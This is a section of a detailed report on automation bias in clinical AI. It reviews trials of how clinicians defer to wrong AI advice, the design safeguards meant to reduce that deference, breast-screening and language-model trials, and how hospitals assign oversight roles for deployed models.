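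Ranked lists did worse, with radiologists giving the first diagnosis on the list as their own answer at least 63% of the time when it was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so the reader stops thinking of other possibilities. The gap between formats is large, but the comparison is rough because GPT-4 made its errors on partly different cases in each format.

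Citations can also mislead. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions and then saw an answer from a language model that cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. They rated whether each source supported the AI's answer and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

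In 48 of the 736 decisions, however, the physician had been right and the AI was wrong. Physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the sources supported the AI, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. Chanda and colleagues did not randomise the citations, and a physician who already found an answer convincing may have rated its sources generously. Even so, a plausible citation seems to do little to stop physicians from accepting a wrong answer.

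### Warning cues

A warning cue is meant to direct clinicians' suspicion to the outputs most likely to be wrong. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) randomised 72 physicians to work through six written cases with or without such cues. All the physicians could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and the researchers had planted clinically significant errors in three of these recommendations. The cue combined a general statement of ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests with a rating of the particular recommendation. This rating averaged the judgments of three language models from different families and was shown as a number and a traffic-light colour.

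Physicians with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the three cases with errors, the gain on those cases would be about 15 points. The overall gain is about half the size of the drop in physicians' scores that flawed advice caused in the earlier Pakistani trial, though the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT.

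The overall score doesn't show whether physicians also treated correct recommendations differently. A green light on a correct recommendation might save them unnecessary checking, but a red one might lead them to reject good advice. It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the traffic light rather than the general statement about accuracy.

The biggest danger is a green light on a wrong recommendation, which would look to the physician like independent confirmation, much like the citations that seemed to support wrong answers in dermatology. This could happen more often in practice than in the trial. Three language models can probably detect an error that a researcher has inserted into an otherwise sound answer. They may be worse at detecting ChatGPT's own mistakes, because the others may well get wrong a case that one model gets wrong. Before relying on such a cue, a hospital should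 test it on errors its AI has actually made and count how many get a green light.

A warning also has to change what the clinician does. In the larynx experiment, less experienced pathologists accepted some of the AI's errors despite low confidence scores. Qazi and colleagues had more success with a traffic light, perhaps partly because it is easier to interpret than a confidence score.

### Judging before seeing the AI

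If clinicians record their own opinion before seeing the AI's, the AI cannot have influenced it, and any disagreement is visible. The best controlled comparison of using AI before and after forming an opinion is *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025). It randomised 70 US physicians to use a customised version of GPT-4 either from the start of each written case or only after answering it themselves. In the second group, the AI also summarised where it and the physician agreed and disagreed, and the physician then had to keep or revise the original answer.

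Whether physicians saw the AI before or after answering made no clear difference to their overall score, which was 85% for those who saw the AI first and 82% for those who answered first. Both groups did better than the 75% that physicians scored before they saw the AI. But on the final diagnosis and next steps alone, physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher. They also took 57 seconds less per case, though this difference could be due to chance. When the researchers left out six physicians who hadn't followed the instructions, the difference was 92 seconds.

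These results are weaker evidence against judging first than they seem. The AI alone scored at least as well as either group, and the researchers planted no errors, so physicians in such a test can raise their scores by deferring more. A fair test would compare the two orders on cases the AI gets wrong.

The evidence on such cases suggests that judging first is not enough. The physicians in Chanda's experiment all gave an answer before they saw the AI's, yet they abandoned 17 (35%) of the 48 correct answers that it contradicted. The Milan radiologists who read first gave way about as often. Neither experiment shows how often the same clinicians would have deferred if they had seen the AI's answer first, so judging first may still reduce deference somewhat.

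Judging first might also reduce the benefit of correct advice. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which decision-support suggestions improved physicians' accuracy when shown before they formed a hypothesis but barely helped afterwards. But late advice can still help in some tasks. Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026), in *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, showed 231 emergency physicians in Türkiye a series of chest X-rays, first without AI marks and then with them. In 339 readings of X-rays that showed a subtle collapsed lung, physicians initially answered that there was none. After seeing the AI's mark, they said they would order a CT scan in 211 of those readings (62%). The AI was right about every image, so the experiment did not test whether physicians who judge first would resist its errors.

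Having the physician answer first can also fail to produce two independent opinions if the AI sees the physician's answer. Everett and colleagues instructed their model to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answers, but the transcripts suggested that those answers influenced it anyway. A physician could then mistake a repetition of their own view for a second opinion. Hospitals can avoid this by giving the AI only the case until it has produced its own analysis.

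Patients may also prefer that physicians form their own judgment before consulting AI. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, participants who read about medical consultations were averse to diagnostic AI unless the physician had formed an independent judgment first.

Asking clinicians to record their own judgment before they see the AI's output suits scans better than risk scores. A radiologist can record a reading of each scan before opening the AI's marks, though this takes some extra time. A nurse could not record a sepsis estimate for every patient each time the software updates its score.

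### Requiring a reason or a choice

Another proposal is to require clinicians to write a reason for agreeing with the AI or overriding it. This should force them to look at the evidence, and it leaves a record for later review. No controlled trial seems to have tested this requirement on its own.

Chanda's experiment comes closest, because the physicians had to judge each source before giving a final answer. Judging the sources seems to have worked well when they were irrelevant, since physicians then rejected nearly all the wrong answers. When a source looked relevant, it gave them a ready-made reason to accept the wrong answer. A required justification could fail in the same way if clinicians repeat the AI's explanation.

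A hospital that asks clinicians for a reason only when they override the AI makes agreeing with it quicker. Some radiologists in the aneurysm experiment already felt they would have to defend disagreeing with the software, and having to enter a reason could add to that pressure. Requiring a reason for both decisions removes the imbalance but takes more time, and with several false alerts for every true one, staff would probably start entering stock answers.

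Offering several options instead of one answer is a gentler way to force a choice. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, tested this with 228 US critical care physicians and six difficult cases. The physicians had to choose a combination of fluids and drugs to support blood pressure. The researchers randomised them to see a single recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or up to three options to avoid. A panel of sepsis experts had already rated every possible choice.

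Physicians chose an optimal treatment in 56.3% of decisions when they saw a single recommendation, 47.9% when they saw options to consider, 42.9% when they saw options to avoid, and 47.1% without AI. Only the difference between the single recommendation and the options to avoid was statistically clear, but there is no sign that offering options helped. Offering options did not help in Spitzer's experiment either.

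The single recommendation was often poor, and always following it would have produced an optimal choice in just 31.8% of decisions. Physicians did better partly by adjusting bad recommendations, for example by choosing a slightly different amount of fluid. One said the AI made them think more because it felt as though "someone else was watching over me judging my decision." Physicians still deferred somewhat, choosing the exact recommended plan in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% without AI. This increase was not clearly smaller when the advice was poor.

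These were treatment decisions, so the result may not carry over to diagnosis. A physician can give slightly less fluid than the AI recommends, but often can't partly accept a diagnosis of cancer.

### Withholding uncertain outputs

If clinicians can't resist wrong advice, software could hide the advice most likely to be wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), with 259 clinicians and more cases of respiratory failure. Each clinician did three cases without AI and six with it. One group saw every prediction. The other group saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the predictions that the researchers had chosen to withhold, nearly all of which were wrong. The table gives the results for treatment decisions on the conditions affected.

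| | Correct decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Predictions shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Predictions withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding a prediction eliminated the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed ones. Clinicians may have taken the message to mean that the patient did not have the condition, even though each had ticked a box confirming that the withheld prediction could be positive or negative. Mammogram readers seem to be reassured in a similar way when the AI marks nothing. Or the predictions still on the screen may have drawn clinicians' attention to the other diagnoses.

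The cases without AI always came first, so fatigue or a change in approach could explain some of the difference from the top row. But the comparison between shown and withheld predictions was randomised, and clinicians missed about as many treatments either way, so the design still showed little benefit.

A real tool would also be worse at choosing which predictions to withhold. The researchers used the known diagnoses to hide every wrong prediction, but a hospital's software would have to choose based on how uncertain each prediction was. In the larynx experiment, withholding uncertain predictions would have hidden all six that missed a carcinoma but still shown two of the three that wrongly diagnosed cancer.

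The message "Assess this patient for pneumonia" may be harder to mistake for a negative result than a statement that the model defers, but this is untested.

### Choosing the flag threshold

A lower threshold makes the software flag more patients, so it misses less disease. This gives clinicians fewer chances to be wrongly reassured by an absent flag, but it doesn't make them any less deferential.

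Lowering the threshold also produces more false flags. In the earlier example, 500 of 10,000 patients have the disease. If a lower threshold raised sensitivity from 80% to 90% and cut specificity from 90% to 80%, the tool would miss 50 patients instead of 100, but false flags would double from 950 to 1,900. Staff would have to review 19 more false flags for each extra patient found, and the positive predictive value would fall from about 30% to 19%.

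Whether that is worthwhile depends on how well reviewers reject false flags. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, AI replaced the first of two mammogram readers. It was as sensitive as a human first reader but less specific at the threshold the researchers had chosen, and the final decisions were less accurate (80.8%, against 85.0% with a human first reader). This happened even though, after a wrong first opinion, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if the opinion came from the AI rather than a colleague. The second readers also dismissed a small number of cancers that the AI had found.

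Experienced reviewers can therefore remove some of the extra false flags, but not necessarily enough to make up for a low threshold. Inexperienced ones may remove fewer, judging by the residents in Kim and colleagues' aneurysm experiment, who accepted many false marks. No trial appears to have compared thresholds to see which leaves the fewest errors after human review. A hospital could estimate this by running the tool silently at several thresholds and then asking its own clinicians to review a sample of the flags. (Some breast screening programmes use the AI's score in another way, to decide which scans need two readers.)

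### Training

Training is the easiest remedy to require, but little evidence supports it. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 20 hours of training did not prevent deference. The warning-cue trial also required physicians to have at least ten hours of training, according to its entry on ClinicalTrialsFinder, and the cues still improved their scores. Other safeguards can evidently help physicians who are already trained, though the effect of training itself remains unmeasured.

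Familiarity with decision support tools may help more than a course. When Jabbour and colleagues withheld predictions in 2025, clinicians who had never used such a tool in practice missed needed treatments more often than they did without AI, by 13 percentage points. For those who had used one, the increase was two points. But the experienced group also included more physicians and older clinicians, and the researchers did not design the experiment to compare the two groups.

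A more promising form of training might be to show clinicians the errors their own hospital's tool has made, including cases of disease it missed, which clinicians seldom discover in ordinary use.

### The designs compared

| Design | How it should work | Best evidence | Cost in time | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes or heat maps | Reveal when the AI relied on the wrong part of an image | Jabbour and colleagues (2023): recovered 2.3 of 11.3 points lost, possibly by chance | Boxes shortened review | Clinicians followed the AI even when its heat map ignored the lungs |
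| Step-by-step reasoning | Lets the clinician check the argument | Spitzer and colleagues: 7.2 points more accurate than with a bare diagnosis | About 125 more words to read per case | Radiologists followed wrong advice about as often |
| Warning cue | Directs suspicion to doubtful outputs | Qazi and colleagues: 7.6-point gain | Unknown, probably small | A wrong green light may reassure (untested) |
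| Judging first | Secures an independent opinion | Everett and colleagues: no clear difference in overall score | About 1 to 1.5 minutes per written case | Clinicians abandoned about a third of correct answers when the AI was wrong |
| Required reasons | Make the clinician examine the evidence | No direct trial; Chanda and colleagues come closest | Unknown; grows with the number of alerts | A plausible source can justify a wrong answer |
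| Several options | Force the clinician to choose | Sivaraman and colleagues: no better than one recommendation | Unknown | Physicians chose from the list whether it was good or poor |
| Withholding doubtful outputs | Keeps wrong advice off the screen | Jabbour and colleagues (2025): 55% correct, against 50% with predictions shown | Unknown | Missed treatments stayed high |
| Lower flag threshold | Leaves less disease unflagged | No direct trial | 1,000 more flags per 10,000 patients in the example above | More false flags, which can mislead inexperienced reviewers |
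| Training | Teaches clinicians to expect errors | No comparison with untrained clinicians | 10 to 20 hours in the trials | Trained physicians still deferred |

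## Does AI with human review improve diagnosis in practice?

AI with human review probably improves diagnosis in breast screening. In a large Swedish trial, radiologists working with AI found more cancers and did much less reading. This result can be consistent with the experiments in which readers overlooked cancers that the AI had not marked, because the overall effect depends on how often the AI misses a cancer. The evidence for language models is weaker, and the largest trial in real clinics found no clear benefit to patients.

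### The MASAI trial in Sweden

The trial, known as MASAI, randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two kinds of screening between April 2021 and December 2022. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram, which is standard practice in Europe. In the other group, AI software scored each mammogram for cancer risk and highlighted suspicious findings. One radiologist then read the low-risk mammograms, and two read the high-risk ones. A radiologist still read every mammogram, but for most women the AI replaced the second reader.

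Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Their main measure was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not find and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. The table also includes case counts from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

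| | With AI | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

An interim analysis in 2023 had already found that the AI cut the radiologists' screen reading by 44%.

The researchers designed the trial to check that interval cancers would not rise by more than 20%, and it passed that test. The 12% fall could easily be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports an absolute fall of 0.21 per 1,000 women, with an interval from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more. The trial is therefore good evidence that hospitals can do much less reading without missing many more cancers,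 but weaker evidence that they will miss fewer.

Sensitivity was statistically significantly higher with AI, as screening found 338 of the 420 known cancers, compared with 262 of 355 without it. Randomisation should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers, yet doctors diagnosed 65 more in the AI group. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but interval cancers fell by only 11, so most of the additional cancers probably would not have come to light within two years without it. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm, and later screening rounds are needed to tell how many.

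The trial also can't show how often radiologists deferred to the AI, because it compared two systems of screening. Interval cancers are an imprecise measure of deference, since many were not visible at screening. ecancer cites estimates that radiologists could have spotted 20% to 30% of interval cancers on the previous mammogram, which would be about 19 to 28 of the 93 in the comparison group. If working with AI had led radiologists to overlook 50% more visible cancers, interval cancers would have risen by only 10% to 15%, which is within the trial's margin of error.

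Other hospitals may not get the same results. The MASAI trial took place in one country, with one AI system, one type of mammography machine and radiologists who were moderately to highly experienced. The researchers did not collect data on race or ethnicity, so the trial could not test whether the AI worked equally well for women of different races and ethnicities. AJMC, a medical news outlet, adds that the trial covered a single screening round, and radiologists may use the software differently after several years with it.

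### An alert that comes after the reader's decision

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a German study of a design in which the AI mostly gives no input until the radiologist has decided. The study compared 260,739 women whose mammograms were read by at least one radiologist using AI with 201,079 women whose two readers both worked without it.

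The software tags more than half of mammograms as "normal" in the radiologist's worklist because their estimated risk of cancer is very low. It also selects the most suspicious 1.5%, but doesn't identify them to the radiologist unless the radiologist calls one normal. An alert then marks the suspicious area, and the radiologist must either change the decision or reject the alert.

Radiologists saw this alert 2,233 times and accepted it 1,077 times, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, or about one cancer diagnosis for every 11 alerts. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, though the second reader might have caught some of them. It will take two to three years of follow-up to learn how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were also correct.

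After statistical adjustment, screening with AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women (37.4 per 1,000 against 38.3). But more than half of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, in which the abnormal cells have not spread beyond the milk ducts, and some of these would never have become dangerous. The increase in invasive cancers detected, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, could be due to chance.

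The study was not randomised, which matters more than usual because radiologists chose whether to use the AI for each mammogram after seeing the "normal" tag. Some read the tagged mammograms in the AI viewer and then switched to other software for the rest, partly because the AI viewer at first lacked a zoom feature they wanted. The mammograms read without AI therefore contained more cancers to begin with. Eisemann and colleagues had to replace their planned analysis with one that corrected for the tag and for differences in who read the scans. The correction worked in simulations, but it can't rule out other differences between the groups. Some of the researchers worked for Vara, the company that makes the software.

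In PRAIM, radiologists may have deferred to the AI's "normal" tag. Among the tagged mammograms, they found 20 cancers in 154,891 with AI and 25 in 107,164 without it. At the rate of the group without AI, the AI group would have found about 36 cancers instead of 20. Radiologists also spent a median of 16 seconds reading tagged mammograms, compared with 30 seconds for those with neither a tag nor an alert.

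On the other hand, tagged mammograms went to group discussion about equally often with and without AI (5.2% and 5.1%), and radiologists in the AI group recalled slightly more of these women. If radiologists had simply trusted the tag, both rates should have been lower with AI. Chance or the way radiologists chose their cases may explain the missing cancers. Deference would also be hard to see in these data, because in 59% of the AI group only one of the two readers used the AI, and the other could still catch that reader's error. Even if deference explains all 16 missing cancers, the alert helped radiologists find many more.

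### How the experiments and the trials can both be right

In the English eye-tracking experiment, readers' sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%, but only for cancers that the AI had missed. In practice, readers also see cancers that the AI marks, and the marks help readers detect them. A calculation with made-up but plausible numbers shows how the two effects combine.

An AI might miss 100 cancers among 1,000 women with breast cancer and mark the other 900. If reviewers working with the AI caught 32 percentage points fewer of the cancers it missed than they would alone, as in the English experiment, and five points more of the cancers it marked, they would miss 32 more cancers and find 45 others, for a net gain of 13.

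| Cancers the AI misses | Lost by reviewers | Gained by reviewers | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 32 | 45 | 13 more found |
| 135 | 43 | 43 | None |
| 200 | 64 | 40 | 24 fewer found |

The break-even miss rate is the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the loss: 5 ÷ (5 + 32), or about 13.5%. Reviewers do better with the AI below that rate and worse above it.

The 32-point loss is a rough estimate from one small experiment, and the five-point gain is an assumption. If the loss were ten points, roughly the most that deference could explain in the larynx experiment, reviewers would do worse with the AI only if it missed more than a third of the cancers. The calculation also ignores false alarms and treats every cancer as equally important.

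Real miss rates are hard to compare with the break-even figure, because they depend on the threshold and on which cancers one counts. In the PRAIM group without AI, radiologists found 1,202 cancers, and the software had tagged 25 of them (2.1%) as normal. This low rate leaves out any cancers that both the radiologists and the software missed. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a much higher rate. It tested Google's software on 115,973 mammograms from the UK's National Health Service and counted cancers for 39 months afterwards. The software missed 46% of them (54.1% sensitivity). The first human reader found even fewer (43.7%), presumably because many of the tumours were invisible or did not yet exist.

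A hospital needs to know how many cancers its own clinicians would find unaided but the AI fails to mark, because these are the only ones clinicians can miss by deferring to the AI. Neither figure measures this exactly. A hospital could estimate the number by having clinicians read a sample of past scans without AI, and would need to check again after a software update.

The calculation also helps explain why PRAIM's design looks promising. Its alert appears only after the radiologist has called a scan normal, so it can't narrow the first search and should cause less of the loss while keeping much of the gain. The "normal" tag lacks this advantage because radiologists see it before they read the scan.

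### Language models with physicians

Early trials of language models found a different problem: physicians made poor use of good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 US physicians up to six difficult written cases. Half could use GPT-4 and their usual references, and the other half had only the references. The group with GPT-4 scored 76% and the other group 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

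That trial took place in late 2023 and probably understates what physicians can now gain. Its participants had to write their own questions to the chatbot, whereas the researchers had refined the instructions they gave GPT-4 when they tested it alone. Over half of the participants used such tools less than once a month or had never used them regularly. In the later trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians with a version of GPT-4 customised for the task did improve their scores.

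*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested an AI "copilot" that makes suggestions without being asked. Thirteen family physicians in Madrid held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In 140 of these, chosen at random, the copilot listened to the conversation and displayed possible diagnoses and further questions to ask. Physicians could submit up to three diagnoses, and after adjustment their list included the right one 74.6% of the time with the copilot and 62.3% without it. The right diagnosis came first on the list in 57.0% of consultations with the copilot and 47.8% without it, but this difference could be due to chance.

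The experiment also measured deference more carefully than most. The copilot ran in the background even when physicians couldn't see it, so the researchers could count how often physicians made the same error on their own. When the copilot's main suggestion was wrong, physicians gave the same wrong diagnosis first in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) if they could see the copilot and in 19 of 47 (40%) if they couldn't. Much of the apparent deference was therefore coincidence. The adjusted difference was 17 percentage points, but the confidence interval ran from 3 points fewer to 37 points more, so the true effect could be anything from none to very large.

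The copilot's benefit is probably smaller in ordinary practice. The researchers chose hard cases and did not let physicians look anything up, whereas family doctors can consult guidelines or a colleague. On the easiest quarter of the cases, physicians did slightly worse with the copilot. At least one researcher was affiliated with Medsys AI, the company that makes the tool. The study used GPT-4o, an older model, in spring 2025, so a current system might give fewer wrong suggestions.

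### Language models in real clinics

The strongest test with real patients took place in 16 primary care clinics in Kenya. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomised 103 clinical officers to work with or without a tool based on GPT-4o. Clinical officers diagnose and prescribe after a three-year diploma. The tool read their notes during the consultation and showed a green, yellow or red light with its advice. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients and counted treatment failures within 14 days, such as a return visit for unresolved symptoms, an unplanned referral or a missed diagnosis.

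Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for the clinic and the clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment matters because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics, one of which contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other. Since the unadjusted failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, it would be unwise to read the adjusted result as a benefit. The trial was large enough to detect a halving of treatment failures, but not a modest improvement.

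A panel of physicians reviewed 2,000 consultations and more often found an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan in the notes of clinicians who had the AI tool. This did not clearly help patients, possibly in part because few patients in either group did badly. The better notes may also partly reflect text that clinicians copied from the AI, which the system allowed.

Clinicians in the trial seem to have ignored good advice more often than they accepted bad advice. The panel rated the advice in 918 of 1,000 red alerts as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 of the 1,000 alerts and partly in 573, and the panel considered their response justified in 284. At least 634 of the 716 unjustified responses therefore involved sound advice.

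Clinicians did not always catch bad advice from an earlier version of the tool. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 consultations from 2024 and found potentially harmful recommendations in 115. Clinicians appeared to adopt more than half of these, 25 fully and 42 partly. Follow-up found that no patients had been harmed. Clinicians' own first notes also raised safety concerns in 547 cases, and the AI's advice at least partly removed the risk in 118 consultations.

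In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), 100 patients chatted with a system called AMIE before an urgent care appointment. AMIE took their history and suggested diagnoses for them to discuss with their clinician. A human supervisor watched every conversation live and never had to stop one. But with only 100 conversations, the true rate of dangerous ones could still be as high as about 3%, and few hospitals could afford to have someone watch them all.

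### Will reviewers keep the skill to review?

The main evidence that routine use of AI could erode the skills clinicians need to review individual cases is still the Polish colonoscopy study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). It retrospectively compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI before the centres introduced it with 648 done without AI afterwards. Adenoma detection fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The endoscopists had an average of nearly 28 years' experience, and after AI was introduced they worked with it on some days and without it on others.

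The drop was probably not just chance (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 points), but the study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused it. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower detection, and more of them were men, which would raise it. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they could not adjust fully for the reason for each colonoscopy, which was unknown in 37% of cases.

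It is also unclear how much the drop would matter to patients. The number of advanced adenomas found, which are more likely to become cancer, barely changed (0.062 per colonoscopy before and 0.063 after), so the endoscopists may mainly have missed smaller growths.

In a Norwegian trial, neither experienced nor less experienced endoscopists clearly gained or lost skill after a period of using AI, once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after that period. Before this adjustment, the six experienced endoscopists found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more in 28.3% of colonoscopies before the AI was introduced and 27.2% after it was removed. For the seven less experienced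 endoscopists, the figure rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI and was 36.3% afterwards.

The two results may be compatible. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once the AI is gone. If so, the loss could persist in hospitals that use AI permanently. The Norwegian trial also did not count polyps under 5 millimetres, so it could have missed a loss confined to small growths. And the AI had not improved the experienced endoscopists' detection, which suggests that they never came to depend on it.

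The Polish researchers published a reply to their critics, including van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They described their work as a source of hypotheses and called for rigorous trials. They also pointed out that a loss of skill could make AI look better than it is. If clinicians who use AI become worse at working without it, their results will also be worse in a comparison group that they examine without AI. This could have happened in PRAIM, where at least 108 of the 119 radiologists read mammograms in both groups.

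Van de Sande and colleagues argue that some loss of skill may be acceptable if clinicians use the time the AI saves on other parts of the job. For example, a colonoscopist who spends less effort spotting polyps could inspect the folds of the bowel more thoroughly. But van de Sande and colleagues also want hospitals to have staff practice regularly with the AI switched off, to preserve the skills they need when it fails. Vaishya and Vaish (2026), in *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, similarly propose requiring trainees to reach a diagnosis before seeing the AI's and then explain where the AI might be wrong.

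Neither proposal includes evidence that occasional practice is enough to maintain skill. Sessions without AI would still be useful because a hospital could measure its clinicians' unaided performance and notice if it was falling. But if the AI improves detection, patients would be worse off in these sessions, so simulated cases or second readings of old scans may be better.

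## Who is responsible for a deployed model, and what does each lead do?

A hospital needs people to run the safeguards described so far, including choosing the flag threshold, noticing when the AI's accuracy drops and switching it off if it becomes dangerous. Some hospitals split this work between two named people for each tool. The clinical lead, a clinician, is responsible for how staff use the tool in care, and the data science lead is responsible for its measured performance. Joyce and colleagues call roughly the same two roles the business owner and the technology owner.

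### Why one lead is not enough

A model that predicted which heart failure patients would return to hospital shows the limits of a purely technical check. *AI Monitoring*, from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), a US non-profit, describes how data scientists evaluated the model by its AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who later returns than to one who doesn't. Random scoring would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. The model's AUC exceeded the usual standard, but when the oversight committee asked how often a high-risk flag was correct, most flags turned out to be wrong.

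The two results are compatible because the AUC does not depend on how rare the outcome is. If the tool in the first worked example only sorts patients into flagged and unflagged, its AUC is 0.85 whether 5% or 1% of patients have the disease, but its positive predictive value is about four times as high at 5%.

A data scientist can calculate a model's positive predictive value, but needs a clinician to judge whether it is acceptable. IHI gives the example of a team that gets ten alerts a week, of which one or two are right, and soon learns to ignore them. Yet sepsis alerts are often no more accurate than that, and many hospitals use them. Whether that accuracy is acceptable depends largely on what staff do with each alert. Eight unnecessary phone calls after discharge may be justified if two other calls reach patients in time, but the same error rate is probably too high if each flagged patient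 gets one of a few places in a home nursing programme.

A clinical lead working alone would struggle to tell why a tool's performance had changed. Suppose the share of sepsis alerts that are correct halves in a month. The model may have deteriorated, or sepsis may have become less common. The data science lead can tell which by checking the model's inputs, sensitivity and specificity. The clinical lead may know of a cause that isn't in the data, such as a new rule on when to order blood cultures, which would change who counts as a sepsis case.

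IHI reports that some organisations add an IT professional to the pair to manage the technical infrastructure. This seems sensible, because a broken data feed can make a good model's output unreliable, and the other two may not be able to fix it.

### How three health systems divide the work

Duke Health, in North Carolina, gives each AI tool a clinical owner and a model owner. Joyce and colleagues describe how it handles patient safety reports that involve AI. If the person filing a report flags AI involvement on the form, an AI clinical reviewer and a central monitor from the AI governance team join the hospital's ordinary safety review and look for the cause with the two owners. The reviewer records the severity, cause and potential for harm, and the owners carry out the remedy. Staff log lesser concerns, such as an awkward workflow or apparent unfairness, in a separate database.

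A strength of this arrangement is that the person who records what went wrong is not one of the tool's owners. Its weakness is that this person has to suspect the AI first, and if the AI missed a case of sepsis, they may see no reason to use the flag. Some other health systems address this by having a specialist review every safety report that might involve AI. It is hard to tell how well Duke's flag works in practice, because the description includes no figures on the errors the flag has revealed, and one of the description's three authors works in Duke's AI governance programme.

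UW Health, the University of Wisconsin's health system, began with a separate workgroup for each AI tool. Liao, Adelaine and colleagues (2022), in *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment*, explain that these workgroups included clinicians, data scientists and IT staff and could work quickly. They tested each tool on local patients, including particular demographic groups. But nobody had an overview of all the models or could hold them to the same standard, so UW Health created a central committee to vet new clinical models. The committee sets up a sub-committee for each model, which keeps meeting after launch to check performance.

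By 2022 this system had overseen ten deployments, two retirements and one decision not to deploy. Liao and colleagues argue that the retirements, and the replacement of some models with better versions, prove that monitoring works. This is weak evidence, because the retirement they describe was of a model that predicted busy days in an emergency department, and the hospital no longer needed it after increasing its regular staffing. That retirement does not show that a sub-committee would notice a model slowly getting worse.

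The committee's remit also has a worrying gap, because it does not necessarily cover AI in an FDA-approved device if the hospital can't modify the model and its performance is already well established. Liao and colleagues give the example of software that checks retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease. Such a tool performed poorly in Indian public clinics, which shows why good results elsewhere don't justify the exemption. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that the committee may also be unaware of AI inside a larger product that the vendor doesn't market as an algorithm.

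Bryan Health, in Nebraska, concentrates on the decision to adopt a tool. A central workgroup decides which proposals need a full review. Five smaller groups, covering clinical care, IT and security, law, quality, and data analytics, then assess the tool using 12 questions each. The central workgroup combines their findings into a single risk profile for the staff who will introduce the tool. But in March 2026, according to Joyce and colleagues, Bryan was still defining how to oversee tools after launch. Other hospitals could easily end up in the same position, because a gradual loss of accuracy, unlike a purchase, doesn't force them to make a decision.

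### Separating deployment from oversight

Joyce and colleagues recommend that the people who introduce a tool should not oversee it. In their scheme, a deployment team that includes both leads proposes how to test the tool, monitor it and shut it down if necessary. A separate governance team reviews the plan and oversees the deployment. If possible, the two teams should have no members in common.

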